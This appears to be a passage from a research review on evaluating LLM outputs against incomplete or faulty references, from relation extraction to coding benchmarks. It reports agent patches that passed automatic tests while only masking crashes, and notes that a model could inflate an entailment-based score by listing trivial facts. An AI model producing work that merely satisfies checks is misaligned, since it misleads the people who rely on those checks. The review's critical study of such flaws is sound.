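| Right level of detail? | Yes | No, too broad | Yes, it concerns one system and one claim |
| Useful? | Yes, the operator could allow more reserve power | No, it does not suggest what to change | Yes, if there is no backup |
| Verifiable? | Yes, from reports of attacks and flight tests | No | Yes, by someone with the full argument |
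| Verdict | Accept | Reject | Undecidable for now |

The budget objection is new but still poor. The monitor objection may identify a serious flaw or a point the engineers have already dealt with. The CERN argument has 506 parts, and a checker who sees only the disputed claim cannot tell which it is. The reviewers gave the monitor objection 2 for the flaw, 2 for the location and 1 for the reason, but those scores measure how well GPT-4 expressed the objection, not whether a backup exists.

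### SQC-Score

Reading every output takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate parts of it. Fan and colleagues' SQC-Score automates checking whether the source supports each output. SQC stands for "subjective question correction", because the method imitates how teachers mark exam answers that can be right in more than one way.

The method first uses a small LLM to pair outputs with reference items that have the same meaning. Fan and colleagues trained this LLM on 5,480 examples of marked answers from Chinese practice exams and 4,460 synthetic examples. A second model then turns each unmatched output into a sentence, such as "This text describes an attack event" for an event, and estimates how strongly the source text entails it. If the entailment score is above a threshold, the output receives that score as credit, and otherwise it receives none.

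Precision = (matches + total credit) / all outputs

Recall = (matches + total credit) / all reference items

SQC-Score is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose ten of system A's 25 unmatched pairs pass the threshold, each with an entailment score of 0.9. The total credit is 9, so precision is 34/50, or 0.68, and recall is 34/40, or 0.85. SQC-Score is 0.76, compared with an F1 of 0.556.

Fan and colleagues set the threshold at the 40th percentile of the entailment scores for the annotators' own answers in the training data, so about 40% of those answers would fail the test. If correct unmatched outputs have similar scores, the test would reject about 40% of them too.

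Fan and colleagues checked 200 outputs that had passed and found that 80% were correct. At that rate, two of system A's ten credited pairs would be wrong. They do not report how many of the rejected outputs were correct, so the 80% reflects wrong outputs that the test accepted but not correct ones that it rejected.

The credit increases only the numerator of recall, so recall can exceed 1. If all 25 of system A's unmatched pairs earned full credit, recall would be 50/40, or 1.25. Adding the credit to the denominator too would fix this. In the example with a credit of 9, recall would then be 34/49, or 0.69, instead of 0.85.

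SQC-Score raised the results of older LLMs on event detection, where a model has to identify the events that a text describes, as it did on relation extraction. Three small LLMs from 2023 gained 28 to 29 points out of 100 over F1, and a fourth gained 12. A model trained on the task gained 9 and remained far ahead, at 77.5 compared with 37.0 for the best LLM. But SQC-Score changes both how it matches outputs to the reference and how it treats unmatched ones, and Fan and colleagues do not report the two effects separately. Some, perhaps most, of the gain may come from accepting different wording.

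Annotators preferred SQC-Score to F1 only slightly. Fan and colleagues showed annotators 800 outputs for each of three tasks and asked which scores were most reasonable, allowing more than one choice. Depending on the task, the annotators chose the best version of SQC-Score for 57% to 67% of outputs and F1 for 50% to 63%.

An entailment test also leaves most of the seven questions unanswered. A sentence about Marie Curie and her husband Pierre entails that Pierre was a man, but that fact is irrelevant to an evaluator who wants the relations between people. Without a check against the task definition, a model could raise its score by listing obvious facts.

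### When running a program settles the question

In software security, a computer can sometimes check an output by running it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs that contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted.

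To show that it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave. The organisers ran the program with that input. If it failed, the flaw was real, whether or not it was on their list.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 known flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25 such flaws across ten programs. The systems had repaired 12 of these flaws. If the list of 63 had been the only standard, all 25 would have counted as false positives, and the teams' combined precision would have been at most 54/79, or 68%.

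Running the input also exposes true errors. Only 62% of the 55 inputs counted for one team, Theori, were accurate. Duplicates did not lower a team's accuracy, since several ways of triggering the same flaw can help test a repair. This is a sensible way to treat restatements that have some value but should not earn credit twice.

A crash proves that a program has a flaw, but a flawed program doesn't always crash when tested. One flaw appeared only the second time the program ran, so some of the competing systems, which tried the input once, discarded a correct finding. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. Another flaw could be detected only with a particular checking tool, which only one team's system handled successfully.

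The same limitation affected a task in which the systems had to assess 13 reports of possible flaws, five of which were false. Three teams had designed their systems to confirm a report only if the system had a matching crash, so these systems could confirm a true report but could not show that a report was false.

Repairs are harder to verify than flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested two AI agents outside the competition and read the repairs that had passed every automatic check. They found 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One repair to an image program stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures, which the tests did not cover.

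## The case that some tasks have no single correct answer set

Checking outputs one by one works only if a well-informed checker can tell whether each is correct. Some researchers doubt that this is always possible when a task involves interpretation. For example, two reviewers of the same scientific paper may list sensible but mostly different weaknesses. If either list became the reference, much of the other would count as false positives.

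Suppose two reviewers each list ten weaknesses, and four appear on both lists. The F1 between the reviewers is 8/20, or 0.40. An LLM that also lists ten, five of which match the first reviewer's, gets an F1 of 0.50 against the first reviewer. The LLM therefore agrees with the first reviewer more than the second reviewer does, even though 0.50 looks low against a maximum of 1.

Adding items to the reference does not solve this problem, because a reviewer might read a colleague's objection carefully and still not consider it a weakness. By contrast, an annotator who overlooked a side effect would normally accept it once somebody pointed it out.

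### Human label variation

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term *human label variation* for plausible differences between the labels people give the same item. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the different views cannot all be right. Labels can vary because the text is ambiguous, the annotators are unsure or hold different opinions, or several options are correct. Lapses of attention are errors and do not count as variation. In one of Plank's examples, someone who is asked whether everything is OK replies that they are just mad at their agent. One annotator could reasonably take that as a yes and another as a no.

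Whether variation is welcome depends on what the data is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which collects the annotators' own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies the view set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing a policy needs prescriptive annotation.

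To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group of 20 got different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal views. A dataset with brief guidelines may therefore record opinions even if its creators wanted a single standard. The detailed guidelines removed most of the variation, so low agreement may only mean that nobody has written adequate rules for a task, and it does not prove that the task has no single answer.

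Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found both effects in political science. They took a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published studies, and each labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them. Thirteen LLMs released between 2024 and 2026 labelled the same texts under the same rules. Agreement among the three researchers, on a scale similar to kappa, ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

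The LLMs tended to disagree with people about the same texts that people disagreed about among themselves. In the seven tasks with the highest human agreement, the LLMs matched one person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but 66% of the time when they did not. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, human agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent LLMs also agreed more with people.

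These results suggest that when a text is ambiguous, an LLM's disagreement with one person's label is weak evidence that the LLM is wrong. Some contested labels may still be wrong, since people and LLMs may also make mistakes on the same difficult texts.

### LLMs and people marking errors in a text

Annotators differ more when they have to choose the passages as well as the labels, which is called span annotation. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared people with six LLMs from 2024 and early 2025. One task was to find errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts and football reports, that LLMs had written from data. Another was to find propaganda techniques in news articles.

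Seven of the researchers then rated 216 of the LLMs' annotations, half from each task, without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% correct and another 9% partly correct. But the correct annotations had only a 24% character overlap with the human ones when the categories had to match, and 51% when category was ignored. An evaluator who used the human annotations as the reference would therefore have counted most of the correct material as wrong.

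The low overlap prompted Kasner and colleagues to check 108 human annotations from the first task in the same way. The annotators were crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. The results were similar to those for the LLMs on that task:

| Verdict | LLM annotations | Human annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partly correct | 14 | 4 |
| Right passage, wrong category | 13 | 17 |
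| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 108 | 108 |

Only 45.3% of the human annotations were correct. This weakens the case for using them as a reference, and also for treating the mismatches as different valid readings. Part of the low overlap must come from mistakes, because 31 of the 108 human annotations were simply incorrect.

A different researcher might also have reached a different verdict on many of the 216 annotations. Each annotation had only one judge, although the researchers discussed unclear cases. Seven members of the team, including four of the judges, had earlier annotated the same 12 texts, and the average F1 between them was 0.44. To qualify, the crowd workers had needed an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' annotations on five of those texts.

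### What human agreement says about a model's score

Agreement can be lower still. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied one-sentence hotel descriptions that an LLM had written from longer ones. Two crowd workers annotated each of 496 examples, marking statements that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. The table gives F1 scores for a second set of human annotations and for two LLMs, measured against the first human set. The strict measure requires the same type of error, and the lenient one only requires the passages to overlap.

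| Output compared with the first human set | Strict F1, longer texts | Lenient F1, longer texts | Strict F1, shorter texts | Lenient F1, shorter texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human set | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The second human set for the shorter texts had an F1 of 0.11, a score that might have led an evaluator to call a model useless. That score therefore cannot show that a model is worse than a person on this task. Scoring higher than people does not show that a model is good, either. GPT-4o beat the second human set on the strict measure for shorter texts, but it marked about twice as many errors as people did and often gave nonsensical reasons.

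Much of the disagreement was noise. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed both attention checks, which required them to notice an obvious error. Experts from the travel company trivago looked at 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. If that share held for the whole first set, a model that marked only real errors could match at most 47% of the reference, so its F1 could not exceed 0.64 even with perfect precision.

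Human agreement is therefore a better standard of comparison than a perfect score, but it is not an upper limit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* in practice treats it as an upper limit, in a study where experts chose the better of two research reports.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs on average, and that the model agreed with the experts' preferences on 65.7%. A model can exceed 71.4% when scored against the majority of three experts, because a majority is more consistent than one person.

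A model that beats the human score is not necessarily more reliable than a person. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a test of whether images match their descriptions, compares each person with the majority of two others but each model with the majority of all three. The majority of two is noisier, which puts the human at a disadvantage. A fairer method is to score both the model and one person against the other people's labels.

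### A second set of valid questions

Another way to test a reference is to have people redo the task, then score their work as if a model had produced it. *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did this for a task in which a model is given a passage and an answer and must write a matching question. Fluent English speakers wrote new questions for 748 examples from SQuAD and 96 from HotpotQA, whose questions should require information from two passages.

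These are the *SQuAD* results on BLEU, the measure of shared word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Source of the questions | BLEU |
|---|---|
| BART, a small model trained on *SQuAD* | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5, with ten examples | 18.1 |
| People | 12.8 |
| People who were told key words from the original question | 27.4 |

People scored worse than both models until they knew which words the original author had used, and then their score more than doubled. BART had an advantage because it had learned the dataset's style from thousands of other questions.

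On HotpotQA, the new human questions and BART's had almost the same BLEU score, 14.8 and 14.6. But when people rated how natural, answerable and complex the questions were, the new human questions averaged 5.45, the original questions 5.14 and BART's 2.80. Many of BART's outputs were not questions. Nguyen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write statements that reused words from the original questions, and all five reference-based measures they tested scored these statements higher than the new human questions.

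A better matcher could reduce the part of this problem that comes from wording, but two valid questions can also differ in content. One HotpotQA question asks for the codename of the campaign for which Joe Foss received a Medal of Honor. GPT-3.5 generated a question asking for the codename of the campaign fought on and around Guadalcanal between August 1942 and February 1943. The answer to both is Operation Watchtower, but the questions have different meanings. GPT-3.5's question fails HotpotQA's requirement to use both passages, though it would be a good question for a task without that rule.

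### How to report more than one reading

Plank mainly recommends publishing every annotator's labels, rather than only the majority label, for at least part of a dataset. Other researchers can then see which items annotators disagreed on and calculate human agreement themselves.

Evaluators can also score a model against each annotator separately. For *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) collected two sets of annotations for 186 claims in Czech and Slovak. They asked annotators to highlight whatever part of a document most convinced them that the claim was true, which left room for personal judgement. The F1 between the two sets was 48 out of 100. Two of the LLMs scored 55 and 56 against one set, but every LLM scored lower against the other. An evaluator with only one set would not have known how much the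 scores depended on the annotator.

These scores somewhat favor the LLMs, because Jarolím and colleagues had to exclude cases in which an LLM failed to copy the text exactly, and those may have been harder. They also report the higher of each LLM's two scores, as is usual with several references. Each LLM is therefore compared with two annotators, while each annotator is compared only with the other.

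Evaluators can also use different measures for clear and contested questions. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tested models on 300 TikTok posts, using F1 for questions on which people largely agreed, such as whether a post was political. For contested questions, such as whether a post was intolerant, they compared the share of people who said yes with the share of a model's five runs that said yes. If three out of five people call a post intolerant, a model that does so in three out of five runs has an error of 0. A model that does so in every run has an error of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

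The two larger Gemma 3 models both had an F1 of 0.95 on whether posts were political. On intolerance, the medium-sized one had an average error of 0.17 and the largest 0.31, a difference that would not have shown up with majority labels. Lists could be scored similarly by recording how many annotators gave each item, so that missing an item everyone listed lowers the score more than missing one that a single person listed.

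Human agreement has to be measured with human raters, whichever statistic is used. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models from different companies labelled the outcomes of scientific questions and agreed with a kappa of 0.60, while the kappa between the human raters was 0.17. Checking only the agreement between the models would have made the labels seem far more dependable than they were.

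### When a difference is an error

When an output doesn't match the reference, evaluators can ask whether a reader could justify it from the text and the guidelines. Without this test, any mismatch could be defended as a different reading, even if the model had marked sentences at random.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate annotation errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label but had to give a reason for each. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

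This removed 129 of the 878 labels, or 15%, and raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only labels with a reason that most of the other annotators accepted, 642 remained and agreement was 0.69. Pairs still had 1.28 labels on average, so some had more than one defensible label. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all of these pairs, so multiple defensible labels would be less common in an ordinary dataset.

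The two tests can give different results. In one pair, the first statement says the price of newspaper preprints may be "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says it can be as high as $5. One annotator labeled the pair a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for that label, while two of the other three accepted it. Two annotators had chosen "neither" because the first statement gives no maximum price, and all four accepted that reason.

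Clear guidelines make such decisions easier. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had language students label sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed a feeling, judged people or evaluated things. Their analysis of the disagreements includes both errors and defensible differences:

| Sentence | Labels | Can a reader justify them? |
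|---|---|---|
| "And I remember we got really badly lost" | No evaluation; feeling or evaluation of a thing | Not the first, because "badly" is an evaluation |
| A speaker mentions people who didn't really like the music | Feeling; judgement of people | Not the first, because the guidelines count only the speaker's own feelings |
| "I think it's been a weird 100 years" | Evaluation of a thing; judgement of people | Both, because the speaker describes the years but may also be criticising what people did in them |

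An LLM can produce a reason for almost anything, so somebody has to check the reason against the source and the rules, as with any other output. Kasner and colleagues asked their LLMs to explain each annotation and found only about half of the explanations fully correct. In one case, a model marked a statement about the length of a football match as an error but explained that the statement agreed with the data.

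## How often unmatched outputs turn out to be correct

Researchers who checked unmatched outputs found that 17.3% were correct for the pipeline that tagged passages with Gene Ontology concepts, about half for GPT-3 on two older datasets, and 73% for the boxes that Yen's system drew around objects in photographs. Some of this variation is real, but some arises because the studies divide by different totals.

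For system A, the LLM that lists drugs and side effects, the annotators missed 12 correct pairs. These make up 48% of the unmatched pairs, which is the valid fraction *v*, but only 32% of the 37 correct pairs and 24% of all 50 pairs. Of the 207 valid critical questions that LLMs wrote, 155 were missing from the theory-derived sets. Like the 32%, that share measures how incomplete the reference was, not how often an unmatched output was valid.

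### GPT-3's apparent false positives

The figure of about half comes from a 2023 study by Wadhwa and colleagues, who had crowd workers recheck the outputs that exact matching had counted as errors. The study used GPT-3, which is now many generations old, so the results don't describe current models.

On ADE, a dataset of drugs and their side effects, the workers accepted 108 of GPT-3's 209 unmatched outputs, or 51.7%. On CoNLL04, which covers five relations in news articles, they accepted 92 of 183, or 50.3%. A third dataset, taken from the *New York Times*, has 24 types of relation, which were too many to describe in the prompt, so GPT-3 did badly on it. The workers instead checked a version of Flan-T5 trained on the same data and accepted 36.9% of its unmatched outputs.

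One sentence in ADE mentions patients with "past clozapine-induced agranulocytosis or granulocytopenia", both shortages of white blood cells. The reference lists only granulocytopenia as a side effect of clozapine. GPT-3 also returned agranulocytosis, which exact matching counted as a false positive.

Three workers judged each output, and Wadhwa and colleagues credited it only if all three accepted it. This strict rule probably lowered the rates a little, though agreement was high (kappa of 0.83). The criterion itself was more lenient, because workers judged whether the relation could reasonably be derived from the text, not whether it belonged in the dataset.

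The workers accepted some doubtful outputs. For a sentence about people in Turkey who have given up hope of joining Europe, they accepted an output that names Europe as the country Turkey belongs to. Other accepted outputs only reworded the reference. In one case, GPT-3 wrote "ivig", which the sentence gives as an abbreviation of intravenous immunoglobulin, where the reference had "immunoglobulin". The 51.7% rate therefore doesn't mean that the annotators overlooked 108 side effects.

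### Did the rival systems get the same credit?

Wadhwa and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 performed about as well as the best systems trained specifically for these tasks. On CoNLL04, its F1 was 76.5 out of 100, compared with 75.4 for REBEL, the strongest earlier system. On ADE, GPT-3 scored 82.7 and REBEL scored 82.2.

But the paper says the LLM scores take the workers' judgments into account, and it mentions no such check for REBEL or the other earlier systems. If those systems kept their ordinary scores, only GPT-3's scores were corrected in the comparison.

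The correction was large. The paper does not give GPT-3's F1 before the correction, but we can estimate it from the counts for CoNLL04. Besides the 92 false positives, the workers excused 56 of 152 false negatives, because the missing relation could be inferred from what GPT-3 had returned. The published precision of 78.3% and recall of 74.8%, which include these corrections, imply that GPT-3 returned about 416 relations and that about 233 of them matched a reference of about 385. Its F1 before the correction would then have been about 58, some 17 points below REBEL's.

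The results don't establish that GPT-3 had caught up with REBEL, because REBEL would have needed very little of the same leniency to match GPT-3's score. If REBEL's precision and recall were both about 75%, excusing one in 20 of its false positives and false negatives would have been enough. A trained system may have fewer correct unmatched outputs than an LLM, since it learns the annotators' habits. But the workers accepted 36.9% of the trained Flan-T5's unmatched outputs, so the share for REBEL is unlikely to have been close to zero.

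In a smaller test in the same paper, Wadhwa and colleagues ran GPT-3 and a trained Flan-T5 on 200 Reuters headlines from June 2023 and had people judge both models' outputs without a reference. Precision was 62.0% for GPT-3 and 74.7% for Flan-T5. This Flan-T5 was not one of the earlier systems, since it had also learned from explanations that GPT-3 wrote, but the result does not support the idea that GPT-3 had matched trained models.

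### References built from databases

Annotators at least read the sentences in ADE and CoNLL04. Many larger datasets take their labels from a database instead, so they omit whatever the database lacks.

Li, Polat and Groth (2023), in *Do Instruction-tuned Large Language Models Help with Relation Extraction?*, trained Dolly, a small LLM, on such a dataset, which is also called REBEL. Two evaluators checked all 453 triplets that Dolly produced for 100 randomly chosen texts. They agreed that 274 were correct, and 184 of those were missing from the dataset.

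Li and colleagues' figure of 67.2% is the share of correct triplets that the reference lacked, not the share of unmatched triplets that were correct (*v*). They do not report how many triplets were unmatched, but 90 of the correct ones were in the reference, so at most 363 were unmatched. The other 184 correct triplets were among these, so *v* is at least about 51%. About 8.5% of all the triplets were true but did not follow from the text. If all of these were among the 184 and were not counted as correct, the lower limit for *v* would fall to about 40%.

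Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025), in *Kastor*, measured *v* directly. They trained three versions of BART, a small language model, to read the introduction of a Wikipedia article about a person and extract up to seven facts, such as an alias or a date of birth. The reference came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. One expert compared the unmatched outputs with the article and accepted a value only if it was in the text and had exactly the expected form. The table gives averages over ten training runs:

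| Training data | Correct unmatched outputs | True errors | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only database entries with a name and a birth date or year | 95 | 198 | 0.32 |
| Entries of all kinds | 28 | 27 | 0.52 |
| Entries of all kinds, corrected by the expert | 70 | 33 | 0.68 |

So for two of the versions, at least half of the unmatched outputs were facts missing from the reference, even though Ringwald and colleagues had already expanded the original test set with correct outputs from an earlier round of checking.

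The same expert checked all three versions against the same 600 articles, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.68 comes from the models. The first version was trained only on entries that included certain facts, and it tended to supply those facts even when an article didn't mention them. The third was trained on fuller data and returned two and a half times as many correct extra facts as the second, with only slightly more errors. Because only one expert did the checking, it is unknown how much the rates depend on that person's judgement.

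### Label faults in text and images

As models improve, errors in the reference can become the main reason that models disagree with it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM can detect that some documents support a claim while others contradict it. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with the reference labels on 93.5% of 2,293 claims and disagreed on about 150.

The researchers inspected 50 of these, chosen at random. In 28 cases (56%), the reference label was at fault, for example because an answer had gone out of date. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves. One article, for example, suggests that cats may be able to read human emotions but concludes there is no evidence they can read our thoughts or emotions. Gemini drew a wrong inference in six cases, and the remaining five involved confusion over which person or thing a text was about.

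The 56% covers every kind of disagreement, so it is not a valid fraction. The published accuracy figures imply that Gemini reported a conflict that the reference did not have in only about 23 of the 150 errors, and missed one that the reference did have in the other 127 or so. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 69%. Because Liu, Halfaker and colleagues inspected only disagreements, they could not find claims on which Gemini and the reference were both wrong.

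Other researchers notice omissions from the reference but do not count them. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Qwen3.5, an LLM that can process images, describe 100,000 photographs from a dataset of disasters and accidents. Another LLM, which did not see the photographs, decided whether each description mentioned particular kinds of incident. A program compared these decisions with labels from crowd workers. The smaller version had 9,859 false positives and the larger one had 10,275. Both had a precision of about 77%.

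Giano and colleagues looked at some of the disagreements and found photographs of bicycle accidents that the crowd workers had failed to label. The models had described these accidents correctly, but their descriptions counted as false positives. The researchers also found two very similar photographs of small outdoor fires, only one of them labelled "on fire". They conclude that the published scores are a lower bound on how well the models describe images, and that the share of errors due to faulty labels cannot be quantified.

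Checking a random sample of a few hundred false positives would give a reasonable estimate of the share that are correct. The scores are a lower bound only if the matches are correct, which is uncertain when labels are as inconsistent as those for the fires. Some of the models' errors were certainly real. For example, the smaller version described a crashed aircraft as a partly submerged boat.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

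Programming benchmarks often use a set of tests as the reference instead of a list of answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem reported in an open-source program. A model receives the report and the code and has to write a fix, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen, most of which the original developers wrote or edited to check their own fix. A patch that works but fails these tests is equivalent to a correct unmatched output.

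To select the tasks, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates and kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 tasks that its 2025 model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task independently, and another team verified any fault they reported.

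They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow, requiring details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide, covering features the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One example of overly narrow tests comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and the task is to make this tool read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The original developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the name is missing from the task description. If a model solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the import fails and the patch counts as wrong.

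One example of a test that is too wide comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The description says that a function misses one solution to a certain type of equation, but the tests also cover two other problems that the original developers fixed in the same change. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI selected the 138 tasks based on the model's failures, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. Applying that rate to the whole benchmark would give 297 faulty tasks, which is almost certainly too many.

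But 16.4% is a minimum, since OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks in this audit. A model can pass an unfair test by making the same choice as the original developers, or by reproducing their fix if it memorized it during training. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that the model had memorized when the developers introduced it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason.

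The 59.4% is also a share of tasks rather than patches. A model can write a bad patch for a task with unfair tests, so we can't tell from the audit how many of o3's failed patches were correct.

### Later audits of coding benchmarks

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two LLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description and tests of each of the 500 tasks and judge whether a reasonable, correct patch could fail the tests. Both judged that one could for 117 tasks (23%). On tasks already known to be fair or unfair in this sense, the pair caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Nearly all leading systems solve those fair tasks, so the false-alarm rate may be higher for difficult tasks.

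Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the unfair test requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed on the 117 tasks. These patches came from the 30 best submissions to the benchmark and had failed only the tests for new behaviour, not those for existing behaviour. With the looser tests, 61% of them passed.

Looser tests can also let wrong patches through. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests of tasks that neither LLM had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. If all of those were wrong, and wrong patches for the 117 tasks passed at the same rate, the share of correct patches, *x*, would satisfy *x* + 0.29 × (1 − *x*) = 0.61, which makes *x* about 45%. This rough estimate suggests that a large share of the failed patches for the 117 tasks were correct. It doesn't cover failed patches for the other 383 tasks, where the share is presumably much lower.

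When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. Less than five months later, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. According to Aggarwal and Hu, that estimate was based on an automated review, which found 27.4%, and human annotators, who found 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Aggarwal and Hu's own method flagged 35% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

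Two other audits produced higher numbers because they counted different things. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks (66%), but the reasons included tests that were too weak as well as tests that were too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and concludes that the tests would reject a correct patch in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%). This is strong evidence about the tests, because the auditing models had to write an alternative fix and run the tests on it. But a task counts if the tests reject even one correct alternative, including one that models rarely write.

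Tests can also accept wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. Some of those rejections may be unfair, since stronger tests can introduce new unstated requirements. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove new tests for 53 tasks because they were tied to the original fix. Still, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 random SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. An evaluator who credits wrongly rejected patches without looking for wrongly accepted ones would therefore overstate a model's ability.

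### The rates side by side

The first seven rows of this table give values of *v*. The others have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable.

| Study | Task and model | Who checked | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Drug side effects, GPT-3 | Three crowd workers, unanimous | 209 unmatched outputs | 51.7% correct |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Relations in news, GPT-3 | Three crowd workers, unanimous | 183 unmatched outputs | 50.3% correct |
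| Wadhwa and colleagues | Relations in the *New York Times*, trained Flan-T5 | Three crowd workers, unanimous | Unmatched outputs, number not given | 36.9% correct |
| Li and colleagues | Relations in Wikipedia, Dolly | Two evaluators, both agreeing | At most 363 unmatched outputs | At least 51% correct, including some the text does not support |
| Ringwald and colleagues | Facts about people, three versions of BART | One expert | About 293, 55 and 103 unmatched outputs per run | 32%, 52% and 68% correct |
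| Liu, Nishida and colleagues | Gene Ontology concepts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini | The researchers | 104 unmatched outputs | 17.3% correct |
| Yen | Objects in photographs, an LLM with a detector | Yen | 296 sampled unmatched boxes | 73% correct |
| Liu, Halfaker and colleagues | Conflicting documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash | The researchers | 50 sampled disagreements of all kinds | 56% due to faulty labels |
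| Giano and colleagues | Incidents in photographs, Qwen3.5 | The researchers, informally | None | No rate |
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified, o3 | At least six engineers per task | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% faulty |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified, any model | Two LLMs, both agreeing | All 500 tasks | 23% with unfair tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best submissions | Tests loosened by an LLM | 2,186 failed patches for tasks with unfair tests | 61% pass |

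### Why the rates differ

The valid fraction depends on how many correct answers a system returns that the reference lacks, and on how many true errors it makes:

*v* = correct unmatched outputs / (correct unmatched outputs + true errors)

The annotators affect only the first number. CRAFT, where experts spent years marking every mention of certain concepts, has the lowest rate in the table. Rates tend to be higher where nobody tried to record everything, as with DBpedia, or where the annotators covered only certain categories. For example, COCO's annotators drew boxes around 80 kinds of object, while Yen's system could name anything it detected.

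That freedom affects both numbers. A system that can choose its own labels and level of detail will find more items that the annotators left out and have more ways to word the items they recorded. But it can also return more wrong or irrelevant items. Asking a model for more answers after it has given the obvious ones will probably lower *v*, even if a few of the additions are good.

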